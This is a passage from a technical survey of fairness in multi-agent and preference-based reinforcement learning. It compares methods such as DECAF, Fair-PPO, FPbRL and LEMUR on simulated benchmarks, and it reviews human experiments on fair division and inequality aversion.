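| DECAF, fair-only | **4.6** | 13.1 | 61.7 |
| SOTO, trained on Gini welfare | 242 | 4.9 | 80.6 |
| FEN | 1,683 | 0 | **94.9** |

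Fair-only training produced the most equal result, but the worst-off agent got less than under split or joint training. The same pattern occurred in the manufacturing environment. A planner who looked only at variance would still choose fair-only training. Variance doesn't reflect the overall level of utility, so it can favour an outcome in which everyone has less. All three DECAF models are fairer than the baselines in this table on every measure, but the measures aren't enough to choose among the three.

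### Gaps between groups

DECAF's main measure treats all agents alike, whereas La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare two groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as a mobility impairment. Their method, Fair-PPO, modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, by subtracting a two-part penalty from its objective. The backward-looking part is the gap between the groups' average rewards in the last episode. The forward-looking part is the gap between the average future rewards the system currently predicts for them. They tried 25 combinations of weights on the two parts.

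One test was a hospital simulation with 300 patients a day. Three learning agents assigned escorts, directed patients to wards and moved doctors between wards. The stakeholders were the patients, who made no decisions. The disparity was the difference in reward between patients with and without impaired mobility.

| Method (backward weight, forward weight) | Patients treated per day | Disparity |
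|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO (0.5, 0.25) | 68.7 | **5.31** |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.25) | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| SOTO | **240.0** | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

Reducing the disparity by 3 per cent barely reduced the number of patients treated, but reducing it by 22 per cent meant treating 35 per cent fewer patients. One Fair-PPO setting was slightly less fair than ordinary PPO. SOTO had a larger disparity than any version of PPO but treated more than twice as many patients.

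The disparity is an absolute gap, which can shrink simply because the hospital achieves less for everyone. It doesn't measure how well impaired patients do, so it can't show that Fair-PPO is best for them. All the methods also sent between 49 and 62 per cent of patients to the wrong ward. The simulation shows that the penalty can influence a policy, but it is weak evidence of how much fairness would reduce performance in a competent hospital.

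The other test was a game in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries, and half the agents in each team can move only every second turn. Under Fair-PPO's fairer policies, agents spent more time ripening berries, which helps others, and less time eating. Fair-PPO and SOTO achieved similar trade-offs between reward and disparity. FEN had the lowest average reward, and its agents ate the berries faster than they could grow back. It also had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents but a much higher Gini index across all agents, so a small gap between two groups does not rule out large inequality within them.

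### Shared resources and selfish incentives

In the berry game, agents can benefit from work that others do. Economists call this a social dilemma: each individual gains by contributing less, but everyone loses if all do so. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, ask whether a fair objective helps agents cooperate in such cases. They give each agent the logarithm of its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the logarithms of everyone else's. At $\alpha = 1$, all agents maximise the same quantity, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. (This $\alpha$ is a degree of altruism, not the parameter of alpha-fairness.)

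Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If a player's partner cooperates, the player scores $(1+\alpha)\ln 3$ by cooperating and $\ln 5 + \alpha \ln 1$ by defecting. Cooperating is better once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.46, so the players don't need to care about each other as much as about themselves.

The main simulation, CleanUp, has seven agents that earn rewards by picking apples. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. Agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards collected about 40 apples per episode. Two agents picked all of them, and the Gini index was near 0.8. Agents trained to maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's rewards collected about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

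A policy that yields 120 apples is also better by the utilitarian standard, so training on the sum failed to maximise the sum, just as training on the minimum failed to maximise the minimum in Jiang and Lu's experiment. Xu and colleagues suggest that when every agent receives credit for every apple, each has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. The logarithm reduces this problem by giving less weight to the gains of agents that already do well. The experiment is evidence that a fair objective can be easier to learn from, but not that utilitarian welfare favours such an unequal division of labour.

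Among agents trained on logarithms, those with $\alpha = 0.7$ picked the most apples, while fully altruistic agents ($\alpha = 1$) had the fewest apples and the highest Gini index. Agents that gave some priority to their own rewards thus produced a more equal outcome than agents trained only on the group's fairness score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples in this version of the game were plentiful for seven agents, and that they have no proof that their algorithm converges.

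Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a related method converges and extend it to the whole alpha-fair family, where a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. Agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and a penalty keeps each change small. In the exact version of the algorithm, the fairness score never falls, and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the shared score by changing only its own policy. This equilibrium may be far from the best outcome, because reaching a better one might require several agents to change together. The proof also assumes that rewards are positive and that every agent sees the full state of the environment.

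The algorithm divides each agent's estimated benefit from an action by roughly that agent's expected return raised to the power $\alpha$. If two agents expect returns of 10 and 1, a benefit to the first counts for about 32 per cent as much as the same benefit to the second at $\alpha = 0.5$, 10 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 3 per cent at $\alpha = 1.5$. When $\alpha$ is high, training therefore depends almost entirely on the agents that are doing worst. If those agents are stuck because they have learned badly, the whole group's learning becomes unstable.

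In experiments in Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, the alpha-fair algorithms picked slightly more apples than versions trained on total reward and had lower Gini indices. A higher $\alpha$ generally made results more equal, except for one algorithm at $\alpha = 1.5$. In CleanUp, the gain in apples was minimal, one algorithm's output dropped sharply at $\alpha = 1.5$, and the earlier method without a convergence proof seemed to do better than the new ones.

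Both studies trained agents to maximise a welfare function of their expected returns, but measured how evenly the agents divided the apples. The low Gini indices are informative because a policy that favoured a different agent in each run could also have done well on the training objective.

### Equal outcomes or an equal say

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* proposes a measure that, unlike the previous ones, depends on who influences the decision. In a multi-agent bandit, a group repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which gives different average rewards to different agents. A policy is a set of probabilities for the options. It is procedurally fair if one can divide the total probability equally among the agents so that each agent's share goes entirely to its favourite option.

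Suppose option X gives three agents rewards of (1, 1, 0), Y gives (0, 0, 1) and Z gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Two agents prefer X and one prefers Y. The procedural score in the table is the fraction of the decision that can go to agents' favourite options without exceeding anyone's equal share.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Total | Procedural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | (1, 1, 0) | **2** | 0.67 |
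| X or Y, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Always Z | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0 |
| X two-thirds of the time, Y one-third | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.67 | **1** |

The study compared five policies in 7,776 simulated settings. The procedurally fair policy averaged 97 per cent of the highest possible total reward and scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality of outcomes. By contrast, the average score for procedural fairness was 0.66 for the policy that equalised outcomes, 0.70 for Gini welfare, 0.78 for the utilitarian policy and 0.82 for Nash welfare. The study concludes that giving agents an equal say worsens outcomes only slightly, while optimising outcomes makes their say less equal. The figures for total reward support the first claim better than those for equality do, because a high equality score was easy to reach in these settings. Even the utilitarian policy, which ignores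 distribution, scored 0.96.

The definition also depends only on each agent's favourite option. If Z gave everyone 0.9 instead of 0.4, all three agents would do better with Z than under the procedurally fair policy, but that policy would still never choose Z. A real group whose members had an equal say could discuss the options and agree on Z.

The simulated agents also do not take part in the decision. A central algorithm estimates each agent's favourite from observed rewards and sets the probabilities for them. The procedural score depends only on the rewards and those probabilities, so it would be the same whether the group voted for the policy or an administrator imposed it.

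## Simulations in which the fairness measure is learned from feedback

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a fairness formula and trained agents on it. In other simulations, the system is not given part of the objective and has to infer it from judgments of its behaviour. These judgments usually come from a simulated teacher, a short program that follows a fixed rule. The program can easily answer thousands of questions, and researchers can compare what the system learned with the program's rule.

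The standard technique is preference-based reinforcement learning, which developers of language models know as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A teacher sees two short clips of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and picks the better one. A neural network estimates a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ for each state and action, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the discounted sum of these estimates over a clip. As in the earlier model of noisy answers, the method assumes that teachers make more mistakes when the two options score about the same:

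$$\Pr(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} .$$

Training fits $\hat r$ to the teacher's answers, and an ordinary learning algorithm then searches for a policy that maximises $\hat r$. The new policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

### Comparing clips by their welfare

A single reward number doesn't record who benefits. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn a vector of rewards with one entry per objective. They call the method FPbRL, for fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning. Its first version appeared in Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps the formula above but scores each clip by its generalized Gini welfare:

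$$\hat R(\sigma) = W_w\Big(\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat{\mathbf r}(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The weights are 1 for the worst-off objective, 1/2 for the next, 1/4 for the one after that, and so on. Suppose two clips have the returns of policies A and C from the first section, (9, 1) and (4.4, 4.4). Their totals are 10 and 8.8, so a model that compares totals predicts that the teacher will pick A about 77 per cent of the time. FPbRL instead compares their Gini scores, which are 5.5 and 6.6, and predicts that the teacher will pick C about 75 per cent of the time.

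The policy then learns to maximise the Gini welfare of the expected learned returns. With four objectives, each update gives 53 per cent of the total weight to the objective currently doing worst and 7 per cent to the one doing best.

FPbRL learns only the reward vector, which estimates how much each objective gains in each situation. The researchers supply the number of objectives, the Gini formula and its weights, and FPbRL does not adjust those weights to fit the teacher's answers.

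Siddique and colleagues tested the 2023 version in three environments:

- In a conservation problem, a manager protects two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. The five actions include introducing otters, controlling their numbers and preventing poaching.
- In a five-by-five grid, an agent collects gold, gems and stones. Stones are more common but worth only 0.4 each, compared with 1 for gold and gems.
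- At a simulated road junction, a controller sets the traffic lights to reduce waiting times on four approach roads.

FPbRL had higher welfare and a lower coefficient of variation than both PPO trained on the true rewards and ordinary preference-based learning in all three environments. At the junction, it slightly increased total waiting time, because the other methods favoured the busier roads. Each road counted as one stakeholder however many cars used it, so the result was fairer between roads but not necessarily between drivers. In the grid, the stakeholders were types of resource, so balancing them doesn't benefit anyone in particular.

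The two preference-based methods also received different feedback, because FPbRL's teacher compared clips by welfare and the ordinary method's teacher compared them by reward. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher who favours equal outcomes can produce a more equal policy, but not how much the reward vector contributes. Training a single reward on the welfare-based answers would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the reward vector.

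### Teachers who make mistakes

In the 2026 version, Siddique and colleagues added simulated teachers that were short-sighted, deviated from their rule or gave noisy feedback. They report that FPbRL still learned efficient and impartial policies.

Random noise mainly increases the number of comparisons needed, but short-sightedness can bias the result. A short-sighted teacher typically weights the end of a clip more than the beginning. Suppose that in one clip person 1 receives 5 in the first half and person 2 receives 5 in the second, while in another clip both receive 2.4 in each half. The first clip has the higher Gini score, 7.5 against 7.2. A teacher that counts the first half at half its value sees returns of (2.5, 5) and (3.6, 3.6). These score 5 and 5.4, so the teacher picks the second clip. Such a teacher's answers make taking turns look less fair than it is, and collecting more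 of them does not correct this.

### Several teachers with conflicting goals

FPbRL treats all the answers as coming from one point of view. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where teachers want different things. It trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers, then trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards. Each stakeholder picks the policy they like best. The system never learns the weights between teachers from feedback. Users who each have their own robot can choose different policies, but users of the same road junction would still have to agree on one.

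The teachers in this study express what they want for themselves, not what they consider fair for the group. In the main test, which uses a simulated running robot called Cheetah, one teacher weights speed and low energy use 60 to 40, and the other weights them 40 to 60. The other environments involve a lunar lander, a hopping robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer.

LEMUR came closer than any other method to an "oracle", a version trained on the teachers' true utilities. On Cheetah, it kept more than 90 per cent of the oracle's return even when the teachers' weights were 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. It still performed reasonably well when up to 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. Each teacher made 3,900 comparisons by default, but 260 were enough to learn adequate policies.

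For each teacher, the main measure uses the best result from any of the six policies. The two teachers' scores can come from different policies, so high scores don't show that any single policy satisfies both. A supplementary test on Cheetah addresses this by reporting the Gini welfare of the best compromise, which was 4,886 for LEMUR and 3,313 for Pb-MORL. Mu, Luan and Jia designed Pb-MORL, in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for a single teacher who compares clips under a stated weighting of the objectives, so conflicting teachers violate its assumptions. Adikari and colleagues describe the welfare score as a diagnostic and leave to future work the question of which compromise is fair.

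Adikari and colleagues also compared LEMUR with FPbRL, which made little progress except with the robot arm, and even there its policy failed to close the drawer. This is weak evidence against a fixed Gini objective, because FPbRL had one policy instead of six and, in three of the four environments, used PPO, which learns more slowly from limited experience. LEMUR itself learned far more slowly when they switched it to PPO. When they kept LEMUR's usual algorithm but replaced the weighted sums with Gini welfare, its results on Cheetah were about as good as before.

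A single policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards also made little progress. Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance. But each of LEMUR's six policies also maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, and those with nearly equal weights have almost the same objective as the single policy. The six policies also share their recorded experience, and removing this sharing harmed LEMUR more than any other change in that test. Shared experience is therefore a more likely explanation for much of the difference.

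In a small test, two members of the research team each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. One had written instructions to favour speed, and the other had instructions to favour calm, low-effort movement. The resulting policies produced visibly different movement, and LEMUR found a compromise between them. The test shows that people can communicate an assigned goal through comparisons, but it doesn't show that the method can discover what they already care about.

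### Learning value systems

Stakeholders can also disagree about which moral values matter most. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means in a particular setting from how much a particular agent cares about it. A grounding function represents the meaning by giving each state and action a score for each value, such as how well the action serves safety. A list of weights, called the agent's value system, represents how much the agent cares about each value. Researchers name the values, and the algorithms learn the scores and weights.

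The study combines comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and even then many reward functions can explain the same choices. The study tests the approach in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Correlated values make the route problem harder. If the fastest routes are also the most comfortable, a driver's choices don't show whether the driver cares about speed or comfort.

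A weighted sum of values also limits which fairness preferences the method can represent. Suppose the two entries of the reward vector are the utilities of two people, and an agent prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 1) and (1, 10). The first preference requires a weight below 4/9 on person 1, and the second requires a weight above 5/9, so no weights satisfy both preferences. One could add equality as a separate value, but the state would then have to include past rewards.

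### Choosing after seeing the trade-offs

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, argue that stakeholders find it hard to say beforehand how much performance they would give up for fairness. Their framework treats performance and each fairness measure as separate objectives, trains policies with different trade-offs between them, and then lets stakeholders choose among the policies.

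Each measure is the negative of a gap in treatment, so 0 means exact fairness. If a policy hires 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of female applicants, its score for equal hiring rates is −0.06. FAReL includes measures for both individuals and groups, and can calculate them over any period of past decisions.

In simulations of hiring and credit card fraud detection, the framework found fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. Policies that were fair between groups were not always fair between individuals, or the reverse, so stakeholders need to see both. Some measures also require information, such as how well rejected applicants would have performed, that a simulator can supply but a real organisation would have to estimate from past data.

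Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, make a similar proposal for one-off decisions. They plot the decision maker's utility against a fairness score based on the utilities of the people affected. In an example using German credit data, policies with separate thresholds for each group can keep about 98 per cent of the lender's maximum utility when fairness means helping the worst-off group. When fairness means equal utility for all groups, removing the gap entirely leaves the lender with less than 75 per cent. A regulator who required equality without seeing these figures might not realise how much more utility the lender would lose than under the alternative.

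The options shown also depend on which policies the designers allow. In the same example, policies with a single threshold for everyone could not come close to equal utility without a large loss to the lender. When the goal was equality, policies that included some randomness achieved better trade-offs than fixed thresholds.

With many stakeholders, the range of trade-offs can be too large to examine. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) reduces this range by sorting each policy's returns from lowest to highest and comparing the running totals. For returns of (9, 1), the totals are 1 and 10, and for (2, 8) they are 2 and 10. The second policy dominates because its first total is higher and its second is equal. Every welfare function that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and the Pigou–Dalton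 principle gives the same ranking. In tests on simulated transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, the method worked especially well with many objectives. An adjustable parameter allows for different fairness preferences.

This filter can't settle every choice. Policies A, B and C have running totals of (1, 10), (4, 9) and (4.4, 8.8), so none dominates another. Someone still has to pick one, and if stakeholders disagree, they need a procedure for deciding whose choice counts. The results of these three studies cover the available trade-offs but not how people choose among them.

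### Adjusting a trained policy

Sometimes a fairness requirement arrives after training, for example because a regulation changes. Siddique and colleagues' inference-time method, introduced in the theory section, adjusts an existing policy $\pi$ by this formula:

$$\pi'(a \mid s, \mathbf R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda \tilde Q(s, \mathbf R, a)} .$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the network's welfare estimate, $\mathbf R$ holds the running totals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a policy picks one action 99 per cent of the time and a fairer one 1 per cent of the time, with rescaled welfare estimates of −1 and 1 respectively. The two actions become equally likely only when $\lambda$ reaches about 2.3. An action that the original policy never takes will still never be taken, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

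An operator can change $\lambda$ without retraining. Using a different welfare function requires training a new network, though the operator can train it on the same recorded runs. The method does not learn the welfare function from stakeholders, and it needs a separate reward value for each objective once the system is in use.

Siddique and colleagues compared adjusted policies with policies trained on Gini welfare from the start. The table gives the PPO results for two grid environments, one with four crops to harvest and one with three resources spread over four rooms.

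| Environment | Policy | Total reward | Highest single return | Lowest single return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four crops | Original | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Four crops | Adjusted | **804** | 724 | 0.03 |
| Four crops | Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 203 | **52** |
| Three resources | Original | 290 | 263 | 0.03 |
| Three resources | Adjusted | **296** | 208 | 0.22 |
| Three resources | Trained on Gini welfare | 280 | 146 | **57** |

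The adjustment reduced inequality in both environments. With four crops, the leading crop's share of total reward fell from nearly 100 per cent to 90 per cent. But the worst-off objective still received almost nothing, so a planner who cares mainly about the minimum would see little improvement. The adjusted policies did much better in the sea otter environment, where they had the lowest inequality and the highest minimum populations of all the methods tested.

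The difference probably arises because reaching another crop takes several steps. The network estimates the value of each step assuming that the agent then follows the original policy, with some random actions. A first step towards a neglected crop is therefore estimated to have almost no value if the agent would turn back under that policy. In the sea otter problem, by contrast, a single action can affect both species.

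As in CleanUp, the total could rise because the original policy had not fully learned to maximise it, so the increase does not show that fairness can be achieved without lowering the highest achievable total. Training on Gini welfare from the start was not reliable either. With A2C, another standard algorithm, it produced a total of 614 in the crop environment, almost all from one crop.

### When the teacher does not fit the model

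The teachers in most of these experiments follow the same model that the system uses to interpret their answers. FPbRL's learning algorithm assumes a Gini formula, and its teacher scores clips by Gini welfare. LEMUR's teachers use weighted sums of reward components, and in the main version the system is given the weights a teacher applied to each comparison, though a version without this information also learned effective compromises. As in Pardeshi and colleagues' test, success shows that a system can recover the kind of rule it assumes, but not that people's views on fairness follow such a rule.

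With two stakeholders, a good fit to a teacher's answers doesn't show that FPbRL's Gini weights match the teacher's preferences. If the teacher cares only about the total, the network can fit the answers perfectly by assigning both people the average of their true rewards. If the teacher cares only about the worse-off person, the network can fit them perfectly by assigning each person twice their own true reward minus the other person's. The table shows the learned returns in both cases.

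| Policy | True returns | Learned from a teacher who values the total | Learned from a teacher who values the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | **(5, 5)** | (17, −7) |
| B | (5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | (6, 3) |
| C | (4.4, 4.4) | (4.4, 4.4) | **(4.4, 4.4)** |

Using its fixed weights of 1 and 1/2, FPbRL picks A for the first teacher and C for the second. Both choices are correct because the learned rewards make up for the wrong weights, but those rewards don't measure how each person is doing. For the first teacher, the learned rewards make policy A look equal even though one person gets nine times as much as the other. Researchers can detect this mismatch in a simulation by checking the true rewards, which they usually don't have when the teachers are people.

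With three or more stakeholders, the learned rewards can't always make up for the wrong weights. For example, no linear combination of three people's rewards makes weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 reproduce the minimum. The system would then get some comparisons wrong no matter how many answers it received.

People may also use information that the model leaves out. A person who has watched the whole run might approve of a clip in which only person 2 gains, because person 1 gained earlier. FPbRL scores each clip on its own, so it could attribute this approval to the rewards within the clip. Real respondents are also inconsistent in ways that random errors do not capture.

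In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared the most common type of simulated answer with answers from a crowd of people on three movement tasks: standing, walking and running. The simulated answers were a good proxy for the human ones only in some circumstances. Fairness is likely to be a harder case, since people broadly agree on what it means to walk but often disagree about what is fair.

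## Experiments on what people judge to be fair

A simulated teacher follows a rule that a researcher wrote for it. To find out what rules people follow, if any, researchers describe a division problem and record which division people choose. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) argue in *On Dividing Justly* that a theory of fair division must be tested against such judgments, and that it is untenable if its recommendations differ greatly from them.

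### Needs and tastes

Their main question concerns a shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados for two people, Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Respondents chose which of five divisions was most just. Two other groups answered the same question with fewer milligrams per fruit for Smith. The table compares the division that gives both people equal amounts of the vitamin with the one that gives the highest total, in which Jones gets all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

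| Smith's vitamin per fruit | Respondents | Total if equal | Highest total | Chose equal amounts | Chose highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 163 | 1,600 mg | 1,800 mg | 82% | 2% |
| 20 mg | 146 | 800 mg | 1,440 mg | 82% | 3% |
| 9.1 mg | 52 | 400 mg | 1,309 mg | 38% | 12% |

In the first two versions, most people chose to help the worse-off person as much as possible, even when this reduced the total by 44 per cent. Most did not when the reduction was 69 per cent. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the same division as maximizing the utilitarian sum in all three versions, so hardly anyone in the first two groups agreed with it, despite the axioms in its favour.

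No single power mean explains this pattern. Someone who ranks outcomes by a power mean picks equality in the first version only if their $p$ is below about −6.8. In the third version, they pick it if their $p$ is below about −3.4. The share choosing equality should therefore have stayed the same or risen, but it fell by more than half. The third group was small, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

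Yaari and Bar-Hillel then repeated the problem with the same numbers, which now described Jones's and Smith's tastes instead of how well they metabolised vitamins. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. Respondents were less willing to compensate Smith for a weak liking for fruit than for a poor metabolism. Of 122 respondents, only 28 per cent picked the division that 82 per cent had picked in the vitamin version, and 35 per cent picked the one with the highest total. When Smith's limit fell to $0.20, 6 per cent of another group chose to equalise and 47 per cent chose the highest total.

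This is a problem for every method in the previous sections that learns a welfare function from return vectors. A vector of utilities does not record whether a low number reflects a need or a taste, so no function of that vector alone can reproduce both sets of answers. Real cases are also harder to label than these. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

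### Equal payoffs and envy

People answering a questionnaire can be generous without giving anything up. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) instead had 204 people in Bonn, mostly economics, business or law students, bargain for money. They exchanged proposals and messages anonymously by computer. Pairs divided four objects, and groups of three divided three objects and a small sum of money. Anyone who had not reached an agreement after 10 or 12 minutes earned nothing for that round.

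Each object was worth a different amount to each participant, so equal payoffs and envy-freeness could require different divisions. When people divide only money, an experimenter cannot tell a dislike of envy from a dislike of inequality, because the person with less always envies the person with more.

Pairs and groups of three both chose a division with the smallest possible payoff gap about 70 per cent of the time. Pairs chose an envy-free division less often, 51 per cent of the time. For groups of three the figure was 31 per cent, even counting divisions that used the money only to reduce envy. Most agreements were Pareto optimal (85 per cent for pairs and 92 per cent for groups of three).

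The cleanest comparison used two sets of problems, each with a nearly equal division and a less equal one. Both divisions were Pareto optimal, but only one was envy-free. In each set, 70 of 72 pairs reached an agreement.

| Which division is envy-free | Typical payoffs, nearly equal | Times chosen | Typical payoffs, less equal | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The less equal one | (46, 47) | **62** | (55, 38) | 4 |
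| The nearly equal one | (47, 46) | **66** | (35, 52) | 0 |

In the first row, person 1 accepts objects worth 46, although the other person's objects would be worth 60 to person 1. Equality clearly counted for more than avoiding envy. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness also has a small effect of its own, because a chi-squared test of the difference between the two rows gives p = 0.042. That test is unreliable when counts are as low as 4 and 0, and Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.12. The data on pairs are therefore weak evidence that envy mattered at all.

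It is also uncertain how strongly people prefer equality. An equal split is an easy compromise for two strangers who lose everything if they disagree, so some participants may have proposed it to secure a deal. Herreiner and Puppe add that the laboratory setting made it easy for participants to compare payoffs, since they could see everyone's. They suggest that envy-freeness might matter more when people know only their own valuations, as the managers of two food banks might.

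*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) cites an experiment by Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi on dividing a continuous resource. Participants considered envy-free procedures fairer than procedures that guarantee only proportionality, a fair-share criterion. Since envy-freeness is the stronger guarantee, their answers don't show whether they cared about how their share compared with others' or simply about getting a larger share.

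### Hiding part of the allocation

Researchers call envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) a counterfactual criterion because people must imagine that a good is missing from the bundle they envy. Envy-freeness up to $k$ hidden goods is an epistemic criterion, which means it depends on what people know. A division satisfies it if hiding at most $k$ goods leaves nobody envious of what they can still see.

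Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023), in *Hide, Not Seek*, compared three kinds of division in an experiment with 360 online workers. Each worker played a pirate who receives a share of treasure and may keep it or swap it for another pirate's share. The 12 questions involved three or five pirates and nine or ten goods. One group of 120 saw EF1 divisions. A second saw divisions that meet a stricter version of EF1, in which removing the same good from a bundle ends everyone's envy of it. The third saw divisions with up to two goods hidden. The researchers treated a low rate of swapping as a sign of perceived fairness.

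People in the hidden-goods group swapped 17 per cent as often as those in the EF1 group and 28 per cent as often as those in the strict group. But these figures exaggerate the effect of hiding goods, because in at least a quarter of the hidden-goods questions the division was fully envy-free, so nothing was hidden and nobody could gain by swapping. When another bundle was worth more, people in the hidden-goods group swapped about 35 per cent as often as those in either of the other groups.

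When a participant's own bundle was the best, the result reversed in one comparison. People in the hidden-goods group swapped 4.5 times as often as those in the strict group, who could see that they had nothing to gain. Participants also took longer to answer the hidden-goods questions and rated them as harder.

Swapping is a doubtful measure of fairness. The instructions and a cash bonus encouraged participants to collect as much value as possible, so keeping a bundle mostly shows that they did not expect a better one. One participant wrote that they would not swap in real life because it would be unfair to the other person. Participants were also told that a missing good might be in another pirate's chest or lost at sea, when the other pirates' bundles included it. A planner who judged fairness by the number of complaints could similarly reduce that number by publishing less about who got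 what. Hosseini (2024) argues that people should be able to verify that an allocation is fair, and hidden goods make that harder.

### How the question affects measured inequality aversion

Economists usually measure inequality aversion with a "leaky bucket". They ask how much a society should be willing to take from a richer person to give one dollar to a poorer one when some of the money is lost on the way. The answers determine a coefficient $\eta$, which is the $\alpha$ of alpha-fairness and equals $1-p$. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2025) cites two surveys of this kind, in which the average $\eta$ was 2.9 among students ($p = -1.9$) and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario ($p = -2.27$).

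They point out that the same coefficient can sound mild or extreme. If the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, a coefficient of 2 means that it is worth taking 4 dollars to give 1, so 75 per cent of the money can be wasted. But a coefficient of 2 also follows from a principle many people would find reasonable, which is that welfare should not fall when a richer person loses some percentage of their income and a poorer person gains the same percentage of theirs, provided the poorer person does not end up richer than the other.

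Suppose two people have incomes of 20 and 10. Taking 6.7 from the richer person and giving 3.3 to the poorer one leaves both with 13.3 and wastes half the money taken. Someone with a coefficient of 2 is indifferent between the two situations. The waste they would accept here is below 75 per cent because that figure applies only to the first tiny transfer, when one person is still twice as rich as the other. They would accept less waste as the incomes converge.

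Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a third question. If two people start with equal incomes and one can become enormously rich at the other's expense, how much may the other lose? The share of the starting income that the second person keeps, however rich the first becomes, is their protected income. It equals $2^{1/(1-\eta)}$ for $\eta$ above 1 and zero for lower values.

| Coefficient $\eta$ | Exponent $p$ | Taken from someone twice as rich to give 1 dollar | Protected share of income |
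|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 0 | 2 dollars | 0% |
| 2 | −1 | 4 dollars | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 8 dollars | 71% |

A respondent who refuses to waste 75 per cent of a transfer has a coefficient below 2. If the same respondent insists that nobody should lose more than half their income to make someone else a billionaire, the coefficient must be at least 2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect their question to push people towards higher coefficients, but they base this on the mathematics, not on respondents' answers. A planner could test it by asking the same people both questions and checking whether one coefficient fits both answers.

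The fruit problem suggests that the differences can be large. With a coefficient of 3, the best of the five divisions in its first version gives Jones nine grapefruit, which only 8 per cent of respondents chose. The equal division, which 82 per cent chose, is best only if the coefficient is above 7.8. The gap may come from the wording, the difference between income and health, or the people who answered. In any case, a coefficient estimated from questions about income is a poor guide to how a hospital's patients want it to allocate care.

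### The same question on ten days

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's answers change when a question is repeated rather than reframed. Online participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants were less likely to notice the repetition.

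Study One described each patient by the years of life they would gain, their child dependants, their past drinking and their criminal record. Study Two used years gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The analysis includes only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two, and excludes sessions in which someone failed an attention check.

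In one hard comparison, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependant and had waited 7 years. B could also work more hours after the transplant but was overweight. Participants chose A 63 per cent of the time.

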